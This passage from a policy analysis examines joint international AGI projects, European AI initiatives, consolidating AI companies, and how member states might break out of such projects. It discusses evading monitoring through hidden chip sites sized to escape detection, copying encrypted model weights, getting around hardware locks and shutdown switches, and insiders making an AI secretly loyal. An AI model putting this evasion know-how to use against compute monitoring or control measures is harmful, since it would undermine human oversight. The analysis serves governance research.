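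The plan would also promise countries in good standing a fair share of resources that AI makes newly valuable. It would distribute the reserved 10% of the project's equity half equally among countries and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would receive about 0.9% of the equity if every country were in good standing. If it joined, it could buy a larger share and would get votes.

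Under the plan, the founders could also refuse a country that offered to invest and follow the rules. Refusing a member or judging a country's standing takes two-thirds of the votes, so neither decision could pass without the United States.

#### When a rival would accept

A rival has to weigh the value of good standing, and its confidence that the members will keep their promises, against what it could achieve by racing or attacking. Suppose good standing is worth 4 to the rival if the members keep their promises and 0 if they break them, while continuing to race is worth 1 and sabotaging the project is worth 0.7. Excluding the rival from AI trade reduces the value of racing to 0.5.

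| Confidence that members will keep their promises | Expected value of accepting | Response without the trade penalty | Response with the trade penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 20% | 0.8 | Races | Accepts |
| 10% | 0.4 | Races | Sabotages |

In this example, the penalty leads to acceptance if the rival has some trust in the members and to sabotage if it has very little. The threat of exclusion could also reduce that trust by convincing the rival that the members want to dominate it. If the rival's confidence fell from 20% to 10%, the penalty would cause sabotage instead of acceptance.

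The promise to respect sovereignty is the most valuable part of the offer and the hardest to believe. In Katzke and Futerman's war game, the lack of this kind of treaty protection is a motive for attack. But they also think that no realistic commitment between states can outweigh a threat to survival. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that American assurances of peaceful intentions would satisfy Russia. Once the project had superintelligence, an outsider that had stopped training would have little power to enforce the agreement.

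The rules on chips make this problem worse. A country in good standing has no right to buy frontier chips, so its ability to restart its own programme would decline as its existing chips became outdated. The longer it complied, the more it would depend on the members keeping their commitments.

Exclusion is also likely to work best as a penalty on the countries that compete least. A state without capable AI companies would lose a lot if it were cut off from the best models, and would give up little by promising not to train its own. China's models are only months behind, so China would lose less from exclusion and give up more by agreeing to stop training. It could also sell AI to other countries that the project had cut off, creating a second trading bloc.

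Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour strong enforcement too, and mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point. They think enforcement is unlikely to lead to military escalation if its targets have agreed to it in advance. Forethought's penalty would also apply to countries that never signed the treaty, so those countries could more easily see it as coercion.

#### Making the offer more credible

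An outsider could trust the terms more if it had some way to enforce them. For example, a rival that had stopped frontier training could get access to the data centres' shutdown switches, which Forethought would give only to the founders. The members would then have to trust the rival not to shut the project down for its own advantage. Letting countries in good standing buy a limited number of advanced chips would have a similar effect, because those countries could resume training if the members broke their word.

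Members could also share safety research with the outsider before reaching any agreement. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal. A bloc would have the same reason to share methods for controlling AI. The outsider could use these methods even if it kept racing, so they would reduce the danger without requiring it to trust the members. Some of them might also make AI more capable, so members would have to decide which ones they could share without helping their rival catch up.

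## Projects by middle powers

Like China, middle powers might respond to American leadership in AI by building more of their own. They could pool their money, researchers and suppliers, but they would start far behind. Europe has about 5% of the world's computing capacity, according to RTVE's *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* (2026). RTVE also cites Stanford University's count of advanced models developed in 2025, which lists 59 from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe, including the United Kingdom.

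A joint project by middle powers could add another competitor to the race or give its members something to bargain with. It could also be too small to have either effect.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December 2026. EFAI will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a laboratory, according to the French presidency's communiqué *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026).

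The organisers value the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, but much of this is not cash. Libnanews reports that private partners have initially committed €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The partners include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. The launch documents don't include a figure for the money the laboratory itself will receive.

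The seven governments are also considering providing 100 million GPU-hours of computing time a year for five years. That is equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI, running continuously. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, a reasonable figure for an Nvidia H100, the annual total would be about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

One year of EFAI's computing time is about one-seventh of the 10^27 operations above which Forethought's draft treaty would restrict training outside its project. To reach that threshold, EFAI would need to spend all its computing time on a single model for seven years, or for a little over two years with chips three times as fast, but it will divide the time among many research projects. According to Libnanews, the value of the allowance also depends partly on whether the laboratory can use enough chips together for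 the most demanding experiments.

EFAI has two parts, a consortium and a laboratory. The member states are setting up the consortium to hold their computing time, and other countries may join it. The consortium will own the laboratory, a non-profit company that will hire researchers and choose projects. An advisory committee of researchers and entrepreneurs will help select the director, the first research topics and the rules for allocating public resources.

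Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes EFAI as a laboratory for frontier AI models that would reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. However, Libnanews and Super Express describe research that goes beyond today's large language models. One example is a model of the physical world, which predicts how a scene will change after an action, such as a robot pushing a box. The computing power under discussion would let EFAI work at the frontier of research methods, but not train a model as large as those of the leading companies.

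#### What open science would do to the race

EFAI's founders want it to practise open science, but they also expect researchers to start companies when results have commercial uses. According to Libnanews, the founders have not yet chosen licences for EFAI's results and models. These licences will largely determine whether EFAI helps every developer or mainly European ones.

If the laboratory published a method that made training twice as efficient, every developer would in effect have twice as much computing power for training. By the rough conversion used earlier, this would let the leading companies reach any given capability about three months sooner. The laboratory would speed up AI development without becoming a competitor itself, and the gaps between developers would stay much the same.

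If the laboratory kept the method for European companies instead of publishing it, those companies would gain about three months on the leaders. Publishing it could increase racing by spreading faster methods, and keeping it could do so by strengthening a competitor. Publishing methods for testing or controlling AI would be less risky because competitors could use them to make their own systems safer.

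If models of the physical world needed much less computing power than language models, countries with few chips could compete at the frontier, and limits on very large training runs would miss some dangerous systems. EFAI's small budget would then be a poor predictor of its eventual influence.

### Which race Macron wants to win

President Macron said at the end of the Paris summit that Europe wanted to win the AI race and had no choice but to accelerate. He was mainly referring to a separate set of industrial projects, so his words conflict less with the laboratory's plans for open science than they seem to. The French presidency announced those projects in Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026).

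Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026) reports that Macron was speaking after a meeting with other European leaders and eight companies: Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. According to RTVE, he had just praised ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Mistral, one of the few companies outside the United States and China that can develop frontier models.

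The governments involved also differ. According to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*, the leaders of France, the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden, Finland and Croatia signed the industrial pledge. Of these countries, Sweden and Croatia are not among EFAI's founders. Italy, Luxembourg and Poland helped to found EFAI but are not on that list.

Macron argued for speed on economic grounds. In remarks quoted by ABC Color's *Europa se fija 5 proyectos de acelerón tecnológico* (2026), he said that every lost week meant missed opportunities and less growth. He asked Europe to move faster because the United States and China were ahead. This is racing on speed, but it does not imply that he wanted companies to do less safety work.

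Only some of the industrial projects could bring a new competitor to the frontier. Mistral and ASML plan to develop European computing capacity for advanced models. ABC Color describes a European hyperscaler (a company that runs data centres on a very large scale) that could compete with American and Chinese ones. Other projects would use AI to design aircraft and cars or develop chips for industry. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told the summit that the next frontier would depend on how industry applied AI and would not necessarily be the most advanced models.

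Europe could compete hard in these industrial uses without putting much pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic to release models early. The European companies have combined research budgets of almost €40 billion a year, according to Antena 3's *Emmanuel Macron anunţă o alianţă a opt giganţi industriali europeni*, but that money also pays for research on aircraft, cars and telephone networks. TechCentral.ie's *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* reports that the companies have not yet decided how to fund the new projects.

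### What a larger project could achieve

Other plans would put much more money into European AI. In July, the European Union invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres for AI. The EU is offering €5 billion and hopes to attract more than €30 billion in total (Loupia, 2026, *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d'euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin*).

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen compared this programme to CERN and promised that companies of all sizes could use the centres to develop the "most advanced very large models", according to European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*. Companies that share a computing centre remain separate, so if several of them use it to train competing models, the programme could add more than one competitor.

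The EU is also holding a competition that comes closer to creating a single European developer. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announces the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which will fund one project to train a frontier model.

Two of the best-known proposals for a joint laboratory have different aims. Public AI's Airbus for AI aims to offer an alternative to American and Chinese models, so it would compete with their developers from the start. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants its CERN for AI to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. If the laboratory found better safety methods and shared them, it could help other developers even if its models competed with theirs.

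The Centre for Future Generations estimates that its plan would cost roughly €30–35 billion over the first three years. OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 that they intended to invest $500 billion over four years in Stargate, a programme to build data centres in the United States.

| Project | Announced or proposed resources | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI | Over €1 billion, partly in kind | Research on new methods |
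| EU gigafactories | Over €30 billion sought, including €5 billion from the EU | Computing power for many developers |
| CERN for AI (Centre for Future Generations) | About €30–35 billion over three years | A joint laboratory for trustworthy AI |
| Stargate | $500 billion over four years | Data centres for OpenAI |

Stargate's planned spending averages $125 billion a year. EFAI's total stated resources equal about 1% of one year of that spending, and the CERN for AI's annual budget would be about a tenth of Stargate's.

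On the same rough conversion as before, a project with one-tenth of the leaders' budget, and so one-tenth of their computing power, would be only about 11 months behind them. It could narrow this gap by learning from their models. The estimate is probably too favourable, because a new laboratory would need time to hire researchers, obtain chips and connect them in data centres. Still, a project that spent €10 billion or more a year might eventually come as close to the United States as China is today, but EFAI has no prospect of this on its current budget.

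#### Why a project behind the leaders could still matter

The Armstrong model predicts more danger when another team enters a race, but it gives every team the same chance of being capable, whereas a middle-power project would start well behind. Suppose China is seven months behind the United States and a joint European project is 11 months behind. An American developer that wants to pause would still have to worry about China catching up first, so the European project would not reduce how long the developer could pause without losing its lead.

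If the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, Europe would become their closest competitor. It would catch up after 11 months if it advanced at the leaders' former speed, and either country might then resume development to stay ahead. A European project that hardly affected the race before the agreement could become the main obstacle to maintaining the pause. The United States and China would have to bring middle powers into the agreement or find a way to limit how much computing power those countries have.

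A large middle-power project has bargaining power even if it never reaches the frontier. Its members could offer to stop training in return for inspections, access to AI models or a share of the benefits. They could also refuse to join a pause in the hope of taking the lead.

### Whether restricted access leads governments to build

Countries that rely on foreign models have reason to fear losing them. The suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 might have persuaded more governments to build their own. At the Paris summit, von der Leyen said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News. She concluded that Europe should invest where dependence was riskiest.

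Her statement shows that restrictions in general influenced European policy, but not that the suspension in particular did, since she named no company and also blamed China. Much of Europe's programme predates the suspension. TechCentral.ie reports that the eight companies at the summit had been coordinating their efforts since February 2025. The gigafactory plan also dates from 2025, and the Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge four months before the suspension.

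The suspension came before EFAI and could have sped up its launch or made it easier to win support, but public statements don't establish that it did either. There is better evidence that repeated restrictions by both great powers gradually strengthened a policy Europe had already chosen.

Restrictions that protect a leader's technology may encourage new developers. The United States could reduce that incentive by guaranteeing its allies access to good models, but the guarantee would help only if the allies expected future administrations to honor it.

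Middle powers can also prepare for a loss of access without training a frontier model. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it, and such models trail the best ones by only a few months. A government would need enough computing power to run these models, which the gigafactories could provide. It would still be vulnerable if developers stopped releasing new ones.

### Threatening to build without the United States

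The AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield argued in 2025 that US allies could threaten to start their own project to gain a place in one that includes the United States. They would need to convince Washington that excluding them could create a serious new competitor, but they would not have to prefer their own project.

Suppose Washington values its own project at 10 if its allies build nothing, and a project whose control and profits it shares with them at 8. If it excludes them and they build a strong project, its own is worth only 5, because it loses customers, researchers and influence. If they build a weak one, its own is still worth 9.

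| Washington's estimate of the chance that excluded allies will build | Value of excluding them if their project would be strong | Value of excluding them if their project would be weak |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| 60% | 7.0 | 9.4 |

Washington lets the allies in only if excluding them is worth less than 8. In this example, that requires a strong allied project and a more than 40% chance that the allies will build it. If the project is weak, Washington refuses even if it is certain they will build it.

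If the United States refuses the allies' demands and they follow through on their threat to start their own project, a third competitor joins the race. The United States might refuse because it does not believe the threat or because it wrongly expects the allied project to fail. If the allies are bluffing, they will remain customers of American companies.

The threat is hard to make believable without starting to carry it out. The allies could sign contracts for chips, build data centres and recruit researchers, but these investments would also make them more likely to finish the project. For example, a project that would cost €30 billion and bring its members €25 billion in benefits is not worth starting. But if they had already spent €20 billion on it to convince Washington, finishing it would cost only another €10 billion, so it would be worth finishing if the negotiations failed.

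EFAI would not be much of a threat by this standard. Its resources are too small to build a strong frontier competitor, and one of its founding industrial partners is American. Any European project would also need advanced chips. American companies design most of these, so the US government could respond to a threat by restricting their sale. The allies would have a stronger position if they bought the chips before making demands.

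#### What the allies would ask for

Allies that joined an American project could use their bargaining power to demand votes on when to pause and how to test models, but they could also ask for profits, contracts and access for their own companies. Only the first kind of demand would directly restrain Washington, so their joining would not automatically make the project safer. The emphasis on growth at the Paris summit suggests that European governments might give priority to the commercial demands.

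If the allies joined, they would also bring more money and computing power to a project that still excluded China. This might prevent a European competitor from emerging but give China more reason to accelerate. The threat would reduce racing overall only if the allies obtained rules that limited the whole project, or an invitation that China could realistically accept.

#### Using chipmaking equipment instead

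ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, give European countries another source of bargaining power that does not depend on building AI. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Back to the future* (2025) suggests that the EU could promise to keep restricting exports of this technology to China if the United States guarantees a supply of AI chips. The think tank was writing when most EU countries faced limits on how many AI chips they could import from American suppliers.

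This approach affects racing even though it adds no developer. If Europe maintained the restrictions, they would help preserve the American lead over China. If negotiations failed and Europe allowed more sales, China could eventually produce better chips and catch up faster. Neither effect would be immediate, because chip factories take years to build and can keep using the machines they already have.

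Middle powers could ask for safety rules as well as chips in such a deal. For example, the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that supply chipmakers could make their continued cooperation conditional on outside inspections of American frontier models. This might restrain Washington more than a small laboratory could, and cost much less than a new frontier project. But the suppliers would have to agree among themselves and risk American retaliation against their companies.

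## Companies inside and outside a joint project

Governments that set up a joint project have to decide what happens to the companies that already lead AI development. The project could replace them, hire one or more of them, or work beside them. Each design changes what the companies compete for.

| Design | Example | What companies compete for |
|---|---|---|
| The project replaces them | MAGIC | Results before the ban begins, then influence over the project |
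| The project hires them | Intelsat for AGI | The contract |
| The project works beside them | The early stages of Brundage's CERN for AI | Customers, chips and staff, and influence over shared rules |

A project can combine these designs. Intelsat for AGI would hire companies and ban frontier training outside the project in its member countries, so companies there that failed to win the contract would have to stop training frontier models.

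### Replacing the companies

A ban on outside frontier training ends the competition to sell the best model, but companies may race to finish their work before the ban begins. Suppose governments announce in January that a ban will start in a year. A company that had planned to begin a large training run in the spring after the ban took effect, following months of safety preparation, might begin it in the autumn instead so that it would own a model no competitor could legally surpass.

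Legal disputes could lengthen this period. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project directly controlled by the US government. The government might not need to nationalise any company, because it could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct supplies towards national defence, to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Companies would have a reason to hurry while the outcome was uncertain.

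Teams within a single project might also race each other, as Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson point out in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). For example, researchers from two former competitors might each want the project to scale up their own design, so they might cut their tests short to have results ready first.

### Hiring the companies

Intelsat for AGI would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Forethought expects the very large training runs to make the work attractive to them. If the project awards the contract to the company with the most capable model, the companies have a strong reason to hurry. If it judges them mainly on security and safety, they have a reason to spend more on both.

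Dividing the work would also reduce the reward for speed. Suppose the contract is worth $40 billion in profit and four companies each have a 25% chance of winning it. A company that could raise its chance to 35% by releasing a stronger model early would gain $4 billion in expected profit. If the project gave each company a quarter of the work, an early release would not increase the company's expected profit. But several companies would then need access to the project's models, which would make theft easier.

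The draft treaty also invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to buy shares in the project. A company that bought shares could earn some of the profits even if it lost the contract, so it would have less to fear from losing.

#### Belfield's allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western AI companies. Belfield models it on the programme that built the F-35 fighter aircraft, in which one lead contractor works with subcontractors from the participating countries. The countries belong to three tiers, which reflect how much they pay and affect which subcontracts their companies can bid for. Belfield acknowledges that the programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

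He thinks nationalisation is very unlikely. Buying the leading companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. A partnership would let the companies keep earning money from frontier AI, giving them a reason to join willingly. The US government would probably make the final decisions. Allies and companies would have no formal vote, but could object or withdraw.

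The partnership would begin beside the companies and absorb their frontier work later:

1. The members agree to buy the next generation of advanced chips and use them to train one frontier model as a pilot.
2. If the pilot succeeds, they decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger computing cluster and a new model.
3. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership. It passes its older chips on to licensed companies and public bodies.

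Belfield's proposal would not ban private frontier training, but companies outside the partnership would eventually lack the chips for it. They could still train smaller models or build products on the partnership's models.

This gradual approach gives companies no fixed deadline to beat, but they could still see the change coming. If the pilot went well, a company that expected to lose access to the best chips might buy as many as possible and train its largest model early.

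### Working beside the companies

If a project leaves companies free to train frontier models, they keep competing for customers. The project may also compete with them, as the public Human Genome Project did with the company Celera, or it may offer them shared facilities and research.

Brundage would start with shared work on security and safety, and pool work on capabilities only later. Companies could share government-supplied power and guards at a data centre while keeping their own chips there. They could also test each other's models for dangerous behaviour. Companies now generally see a competitor's model only when it goes on sale, even though some of the best people to test it work for competitors.

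Companies might join to avoid strict regulation or nationalisation, to win business from governments, or for prestige. Brundage suggests small steps to limit the risk to each company. One company might pledge 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its pledge to 3%. Companies could also sign a contract that takes effect only once enough others have signed.

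These early steps would do little to slow a race, because a company that pledged 3% of its computing power could still use the other 97% to compete. Brundage expects stronger consolidation to follow as joint testing shows which designs and teams can best handle dangerous capabilities. Even then, he would leave less capable systems outside the project.

Companies would compete for influence over the shared rules. Brundage warns that a member with a secret AI project could use its votes to slow the collaboration while its own project caught up.

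### The case for one developer

A single developer could stop when it saw signs of danger without losing customers to a less careful company. Separate companies set their own rules. Hastings-Woodhouse compared how much each company would let its "effective compute" grow between rounds of safety tests. Effective compute measures training computation and also counts improvements in methods. In 2025, OpenAI's limit was a factor of two, Anthropic's was four and Google DeepMind's was six. OpenAI would test four times over a 16-fold increase, Anthropic twice and Google DeepMind once.

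Anthropic's policy at the time also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one standard for pausing, and its leaders would not have to worry that a domestic competitor had a weaker one.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development, but describes how a centralised project could make pauses easier. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, and increasingly senior people would have to approve longer stops. Technical teams would also need approval from a board of experts before training a model, using it internally or giving it more access to computers or data. Fear of falling behind foreign competitors could still weaken these rules, and the project might accept some risk of catastrophe if tests were inconclusive.

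Consolidation could also make AI models harder to steal. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels, of which only the top two protect against determined states. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company met even the third. Reaching the top two could mean vetting employees' finances, banning personal devices and making researchers work in windowless rooms. Belfield expects this to slow research and drive staff away, so companies are unlikely to do it unless their competitors must do the same.

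Advanced AI could endanger everyone, so Brundage also thinks that neither a company seeking profit nor a government pursuing its national interest should decide alone how to build it.

Having fewer developers may also leave fewer opportunities for a disaster. If each of four developers had an independent 10% chance of losing control of its system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 34%, compared with 10% for a single developer. The difference would be smaller if the four used similar methods and tended to make the same mistakes.

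### The case against one developer

Hadshar and Davidson are very uncertain, but they think consolidating Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies limit each other's power. Their experts can recognise and expose misconduct at other companies, and each company has to offer good systems or lose customers to a competitor. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. Someone inside it could also more easily make the AI secretly loyal to them, because fewer outsiders would have the skills to find out.

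Control of the only frontier project would be much more valuable than control of one company among several, so officials, politicians and company executives might compete for it as hard as the companies once competed for customers.

The project could limit its own power by training and testing the basic models and letting many companies adapt and sell them. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this arrangement would last. The project's leaders could stop sharing access, whereas companies with competitors have to sell good products to survive.

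Brundage is more hopeful that governments can centralize AI development without giving a few people control of it. He points out that electricity suppliers are often monopolies, but governments require them to provide wide access. For AI, he suggests seeking broad approval for the most important decisions and leaving some of them to randomly chosen people with no stake in a company or country.

A joint project could slow innovation or speed it up. Belfield warns that replacing about four projects with one could reduce the variety of approaches and add bureaucracy. Brundage expects faster progress once companies pool their work, because their discoveries only partly overlap. Less innovation might reduce racing, but it could also delay new safety methods.

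Consolidation would also end some useful competition. Companies can gain by finding faults in each other's systems, publishing safety research to look responsible, or selling safer products to customers who can tell which products are safer. Hadshar and Davidson think these incentives, together with regulation, could make competition between Western companies much less dangerous.

They would be more favourable to a single project if someone found reliable ways to limit its power, if governments could protect only one project from theft, or if governments couldn't regulate several companies effectively. Regulation could be fairly centralised even if companies remained separate. For example, they could need approval from a single body before training a much more capable model.

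They also reject the argument that rising costs make a single project inevitable. If developing AGI costs each developer $1 trillion and brings in $2.5 trillion in total revenue, two developers could split the revenue and both make a profit.

An international project would answer part of their objection, because member governments could check one another. But it would still remove the competing companies, and under a plan like Belfield's the United States would keep most of the control.

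### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A company can also promise to leave the race voluntarily. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". An international project could qualify, since the promise isn't limited to companies.

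Before acting on its promise to assist another project, OpenAI would have to decide whether that project shared its values and was close enough to AGI. It would also have to accept that it was behind, which would be hardest in a close race, when the promise would be most useful. If every company made the same promise, each might hurry to become the project that the others had to assist.

In October 2025, OpenAI finished turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the charter. But the campaign group says the promise is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

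The new structure may also make OpenAI less willing to keep the promise. The nonprofit that oversees the company will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed over caution. The extra shares would also give the nonprofit a financial reason to oppose helping a competitor.

Altman (2026) omits the promise from *Our principles*. He expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This could include assisting another project, but he doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing. Euronews (2026), which compares the principles with the charter, highlights Altman's aim of giving everyone access to AI and preventing a few people from gaining too much power. That aim fits poorly with letting a single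 project lead.

OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026, so it had not openly withdrawn the promise. However, the company is not known to have acted on it.

### Slowing down without merging

Companies could also remain separate and slow down together. Amodei calls for this kind of pacing in a 2026 essay, and Altman's principles allow for it. Unlike a single project, a pacing agreement would keep several independent developers that could check each other's work. Companies also wouldn't have to compete for a government contract.

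But companies that stayed separate would still profit from finishing first, so each would have a reason to break the agreement. The formal model of pacing suggests that the agreement would be more stable if companies opened their unreleased models to inspection. A merged project would need fewer inspections among its members, but both arrangements would have to deal with developers that refused to join.

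Competition law is another obstacle. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back products, because such agreements tend to raise prices and reduce choice. A court might see an agreement to delay stronger AI models the same way, even if its purpose was safety. Brundage, who says he is not a lawyer, notes that US antitrust law has no exception for safety. He suspects that governments would have to give special permission for at least some of the cooperation in his CERN for AI.

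A company can avoid this problem by deciding on its own to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused training after the hacking incidents of July 2026, but it has no assurance that its competitors will do the same. Brundage's conditional contract would provide that assurance, since no company would have to slow down until enough had signed. However, because the contract is an agreement between competitors, it could require permission that a company acting alone doesn't need.

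Governments could approve a pacing agreement or set the pace themselves by law. Approval from one government might not protect companies that also do business elsewhere, so several governments might need to act together. The members of an international project could permit pacing in their founding treaty, but governments could also permit it in a treaty that covered nothing else. This would slow development without creating a single developer, as long as governments could enforce the limits on companies that still wanted to win.

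## Breakout by members of a joint project

Governments that join a project may keep competing with each other inside it. If one of them broke out and built advanced AI on its own, it would restart the race with the project's own results to build on. A breakout could take several forms:

- **Hidden programme:** A government secretly trains models outside the project, on chips it has not declared.
- **Copying:** It takes the project's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without repeating the training.
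- **Returning staff:** Its researchers come home with new skills, as British scientists did after working on the Manhattan Project.
- **Leaving late:** It follows the rules while the project is useful and leaves once it expects to do better alone.

A member that plans to leave late may break no rule until the day it goes, so inspectors would have nothing to find.

### When leaving pays

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model this choice for two rival powers that have agreed to limit AI. The same reasoning applies to two members of a joint project. Staying is worth 1 to each member. If one leaves, a race begins, which that member wins with probability q. Winning is worth W and losing is worth 0. The race has a probability c of ending in a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both.

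Leaving is therefore worth W × (1 − c) × q, and a member stays if this is less than 1. Aarne and Petrie consider a W of 1.5 and a c of 10% reasonable. With those values, a member would leave only if its chance of winning were above 74%. If W is 2, the threshold falls to 56%, but also raising c to 33% brings it back to about 75%.

The chance of winning depends on how soon the other members notice and how quickly they respond. Suppose members A and B are equally strong, and A leaves secretly. If B notices after four months and needs another two to start its own programme, A has a six-month head start. The table uses Aarne and Petrie's values for W and c, but the chances of winning are invented.

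| Time A needs to finish AGI alone | A's head start | A's chance of winning | Value of leaving | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 months | 60% | 0.81 | Stay |
| 5 months | 6 months | 95% | 1.28 | Leave |
| 5 months | 1 month | 65% | 0.88 | Stay |

If member A breaks out when it is three years from AGI, member B has time to catch up, but if A is only five months away, it finishes before B has started. Inspections that were good enough in the project's early years may therefore be too slow near the end, when members most need them.

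Fear of a catastrophe could still keep A in the project. If c were 35% in the second row, leaving would be worth only 0.93. But members of a successful project would learn how to make AI safer, and A would take those methods with it. This would make a breakout less dangerous and therefore more tempting. If the methods reduced c to 10%, A would leave.

### What each member could take

Under Forethought's Intelsat for AGI plan, half the project's computing power would be in the United States. If the United States left and kept that half, losing the other half would set it back by about three months of progress, using the rough conversion from earlier. It would also lose Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and German supplies for making new chips, but its existing chips would keep working.

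If the other eight founders divided the rest of the project's computing power equally, each would have about 6% of the total. A founder that left alone with that share would lag by about 13 months and would have little hope of winning unless it also took a nearly finished model.

Members could also have other chips, since Forethought's draft treaty lets them buy frontier chips and the training ban would not stop companies from running large commercial data centres. A government that left could use those data centres for frontier training.

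### Safeguards in the Intelsat for AGI plan

The ban on outside frontier training makes a breakout illegal but can't stop one that the other members fail to detect. It also covers only training runs above 10^27 operations, and a member that had copied the project's model could improve it with far less. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a limit of 10^23 operations on further training of existing models. At the speed assumed earlier, 100 Nvidia H100s could perform that many operations in about a month. Running many copies of the model would still take a lot of chips, so a small hidden site would be more useful for improving a stolen model than for using it widely.

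Spreading data centres over several countries prevents one government from seizing them all. It also gives each host government physical access to some of the project's chips, and gives thieves more sites to target.

MacAskill intends the shutdown switches to deter an American takeover, but they would have to keep working after American forces or officials seized the buildings. They also can't retrieve a model that someone has already copied.

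The founders would have to decide how many of them must agree to a shutdown. If any one could order it, each could threaten to stop the project unless it got its way. If several had to agree, the United States could gain time by persuading a few to wait. Aarne and Petrie find a similar problem with chips that stop working unless member states regularly sign an update. If every state has to sign, any of them can demand concessions by threatening to refuse, while a majority rule lets a group of states act together against one. A state that had found a way around the lock on its own chips could also refuse to sign updates for the others, disabling its competitors' chips as it left.

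One argument is that monitoring might hold an agreement together better than locks would, because it lets partners race as soon as they detect a violation. With locks, they may remain bound while the state that broke out is free.

The plan would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part. Decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would need five partners, but six partners could also decrypt the weights without the United States. MacAskill proposes this only "if technically feasible".

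Dividing the key protects a stored copy of the weights, but a data centre needs usable weights whenever it trains or runs the model. That working copy is safe only if the hardware can hide it from the people who control the building. Aarne and Petrie warn that extracting a powerful model might require compromising just one device. Dividing the key also does not stop developers who remember how they trained the model from training another.

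The voting rules weaken all of these safeguards. Enforcing the agreement counts as a major decision, so the United States could use its 52% of the votes to veto any formal penalty for its own breakout. The partners would have to act outside the treaty, for example by refusing to sell chipmaking equipment to the United States.

### Finding hidden chips

Monitoring works best on chips that governments know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements. It considers declared data centres controllable, because inspectors can have the power cut off if they can't tell what the chips are doing. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Monitoring is weakest for existing chips that a government has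 hidden.

Epoch AI's public records trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is, and smaller data centres are harder to detect. The times in the table below assume the same chip speed as before, and the last column assumes the 7.5-fold improvement in methods that Mertens and colleagues estimated.

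| Hidden site, in H100 chips or the equivalent | How easy it is to find | Time to perform 10^27 operations | Time for equivalent training with better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 9–10 months | 5–6 weeks |
| 10,000 | Usually visible from its cooling plant, unless someone disguises it | 8 years | 13 months |
| 1,000 | Cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel | 79 years | 11 years |
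| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | Centuries | About a century |

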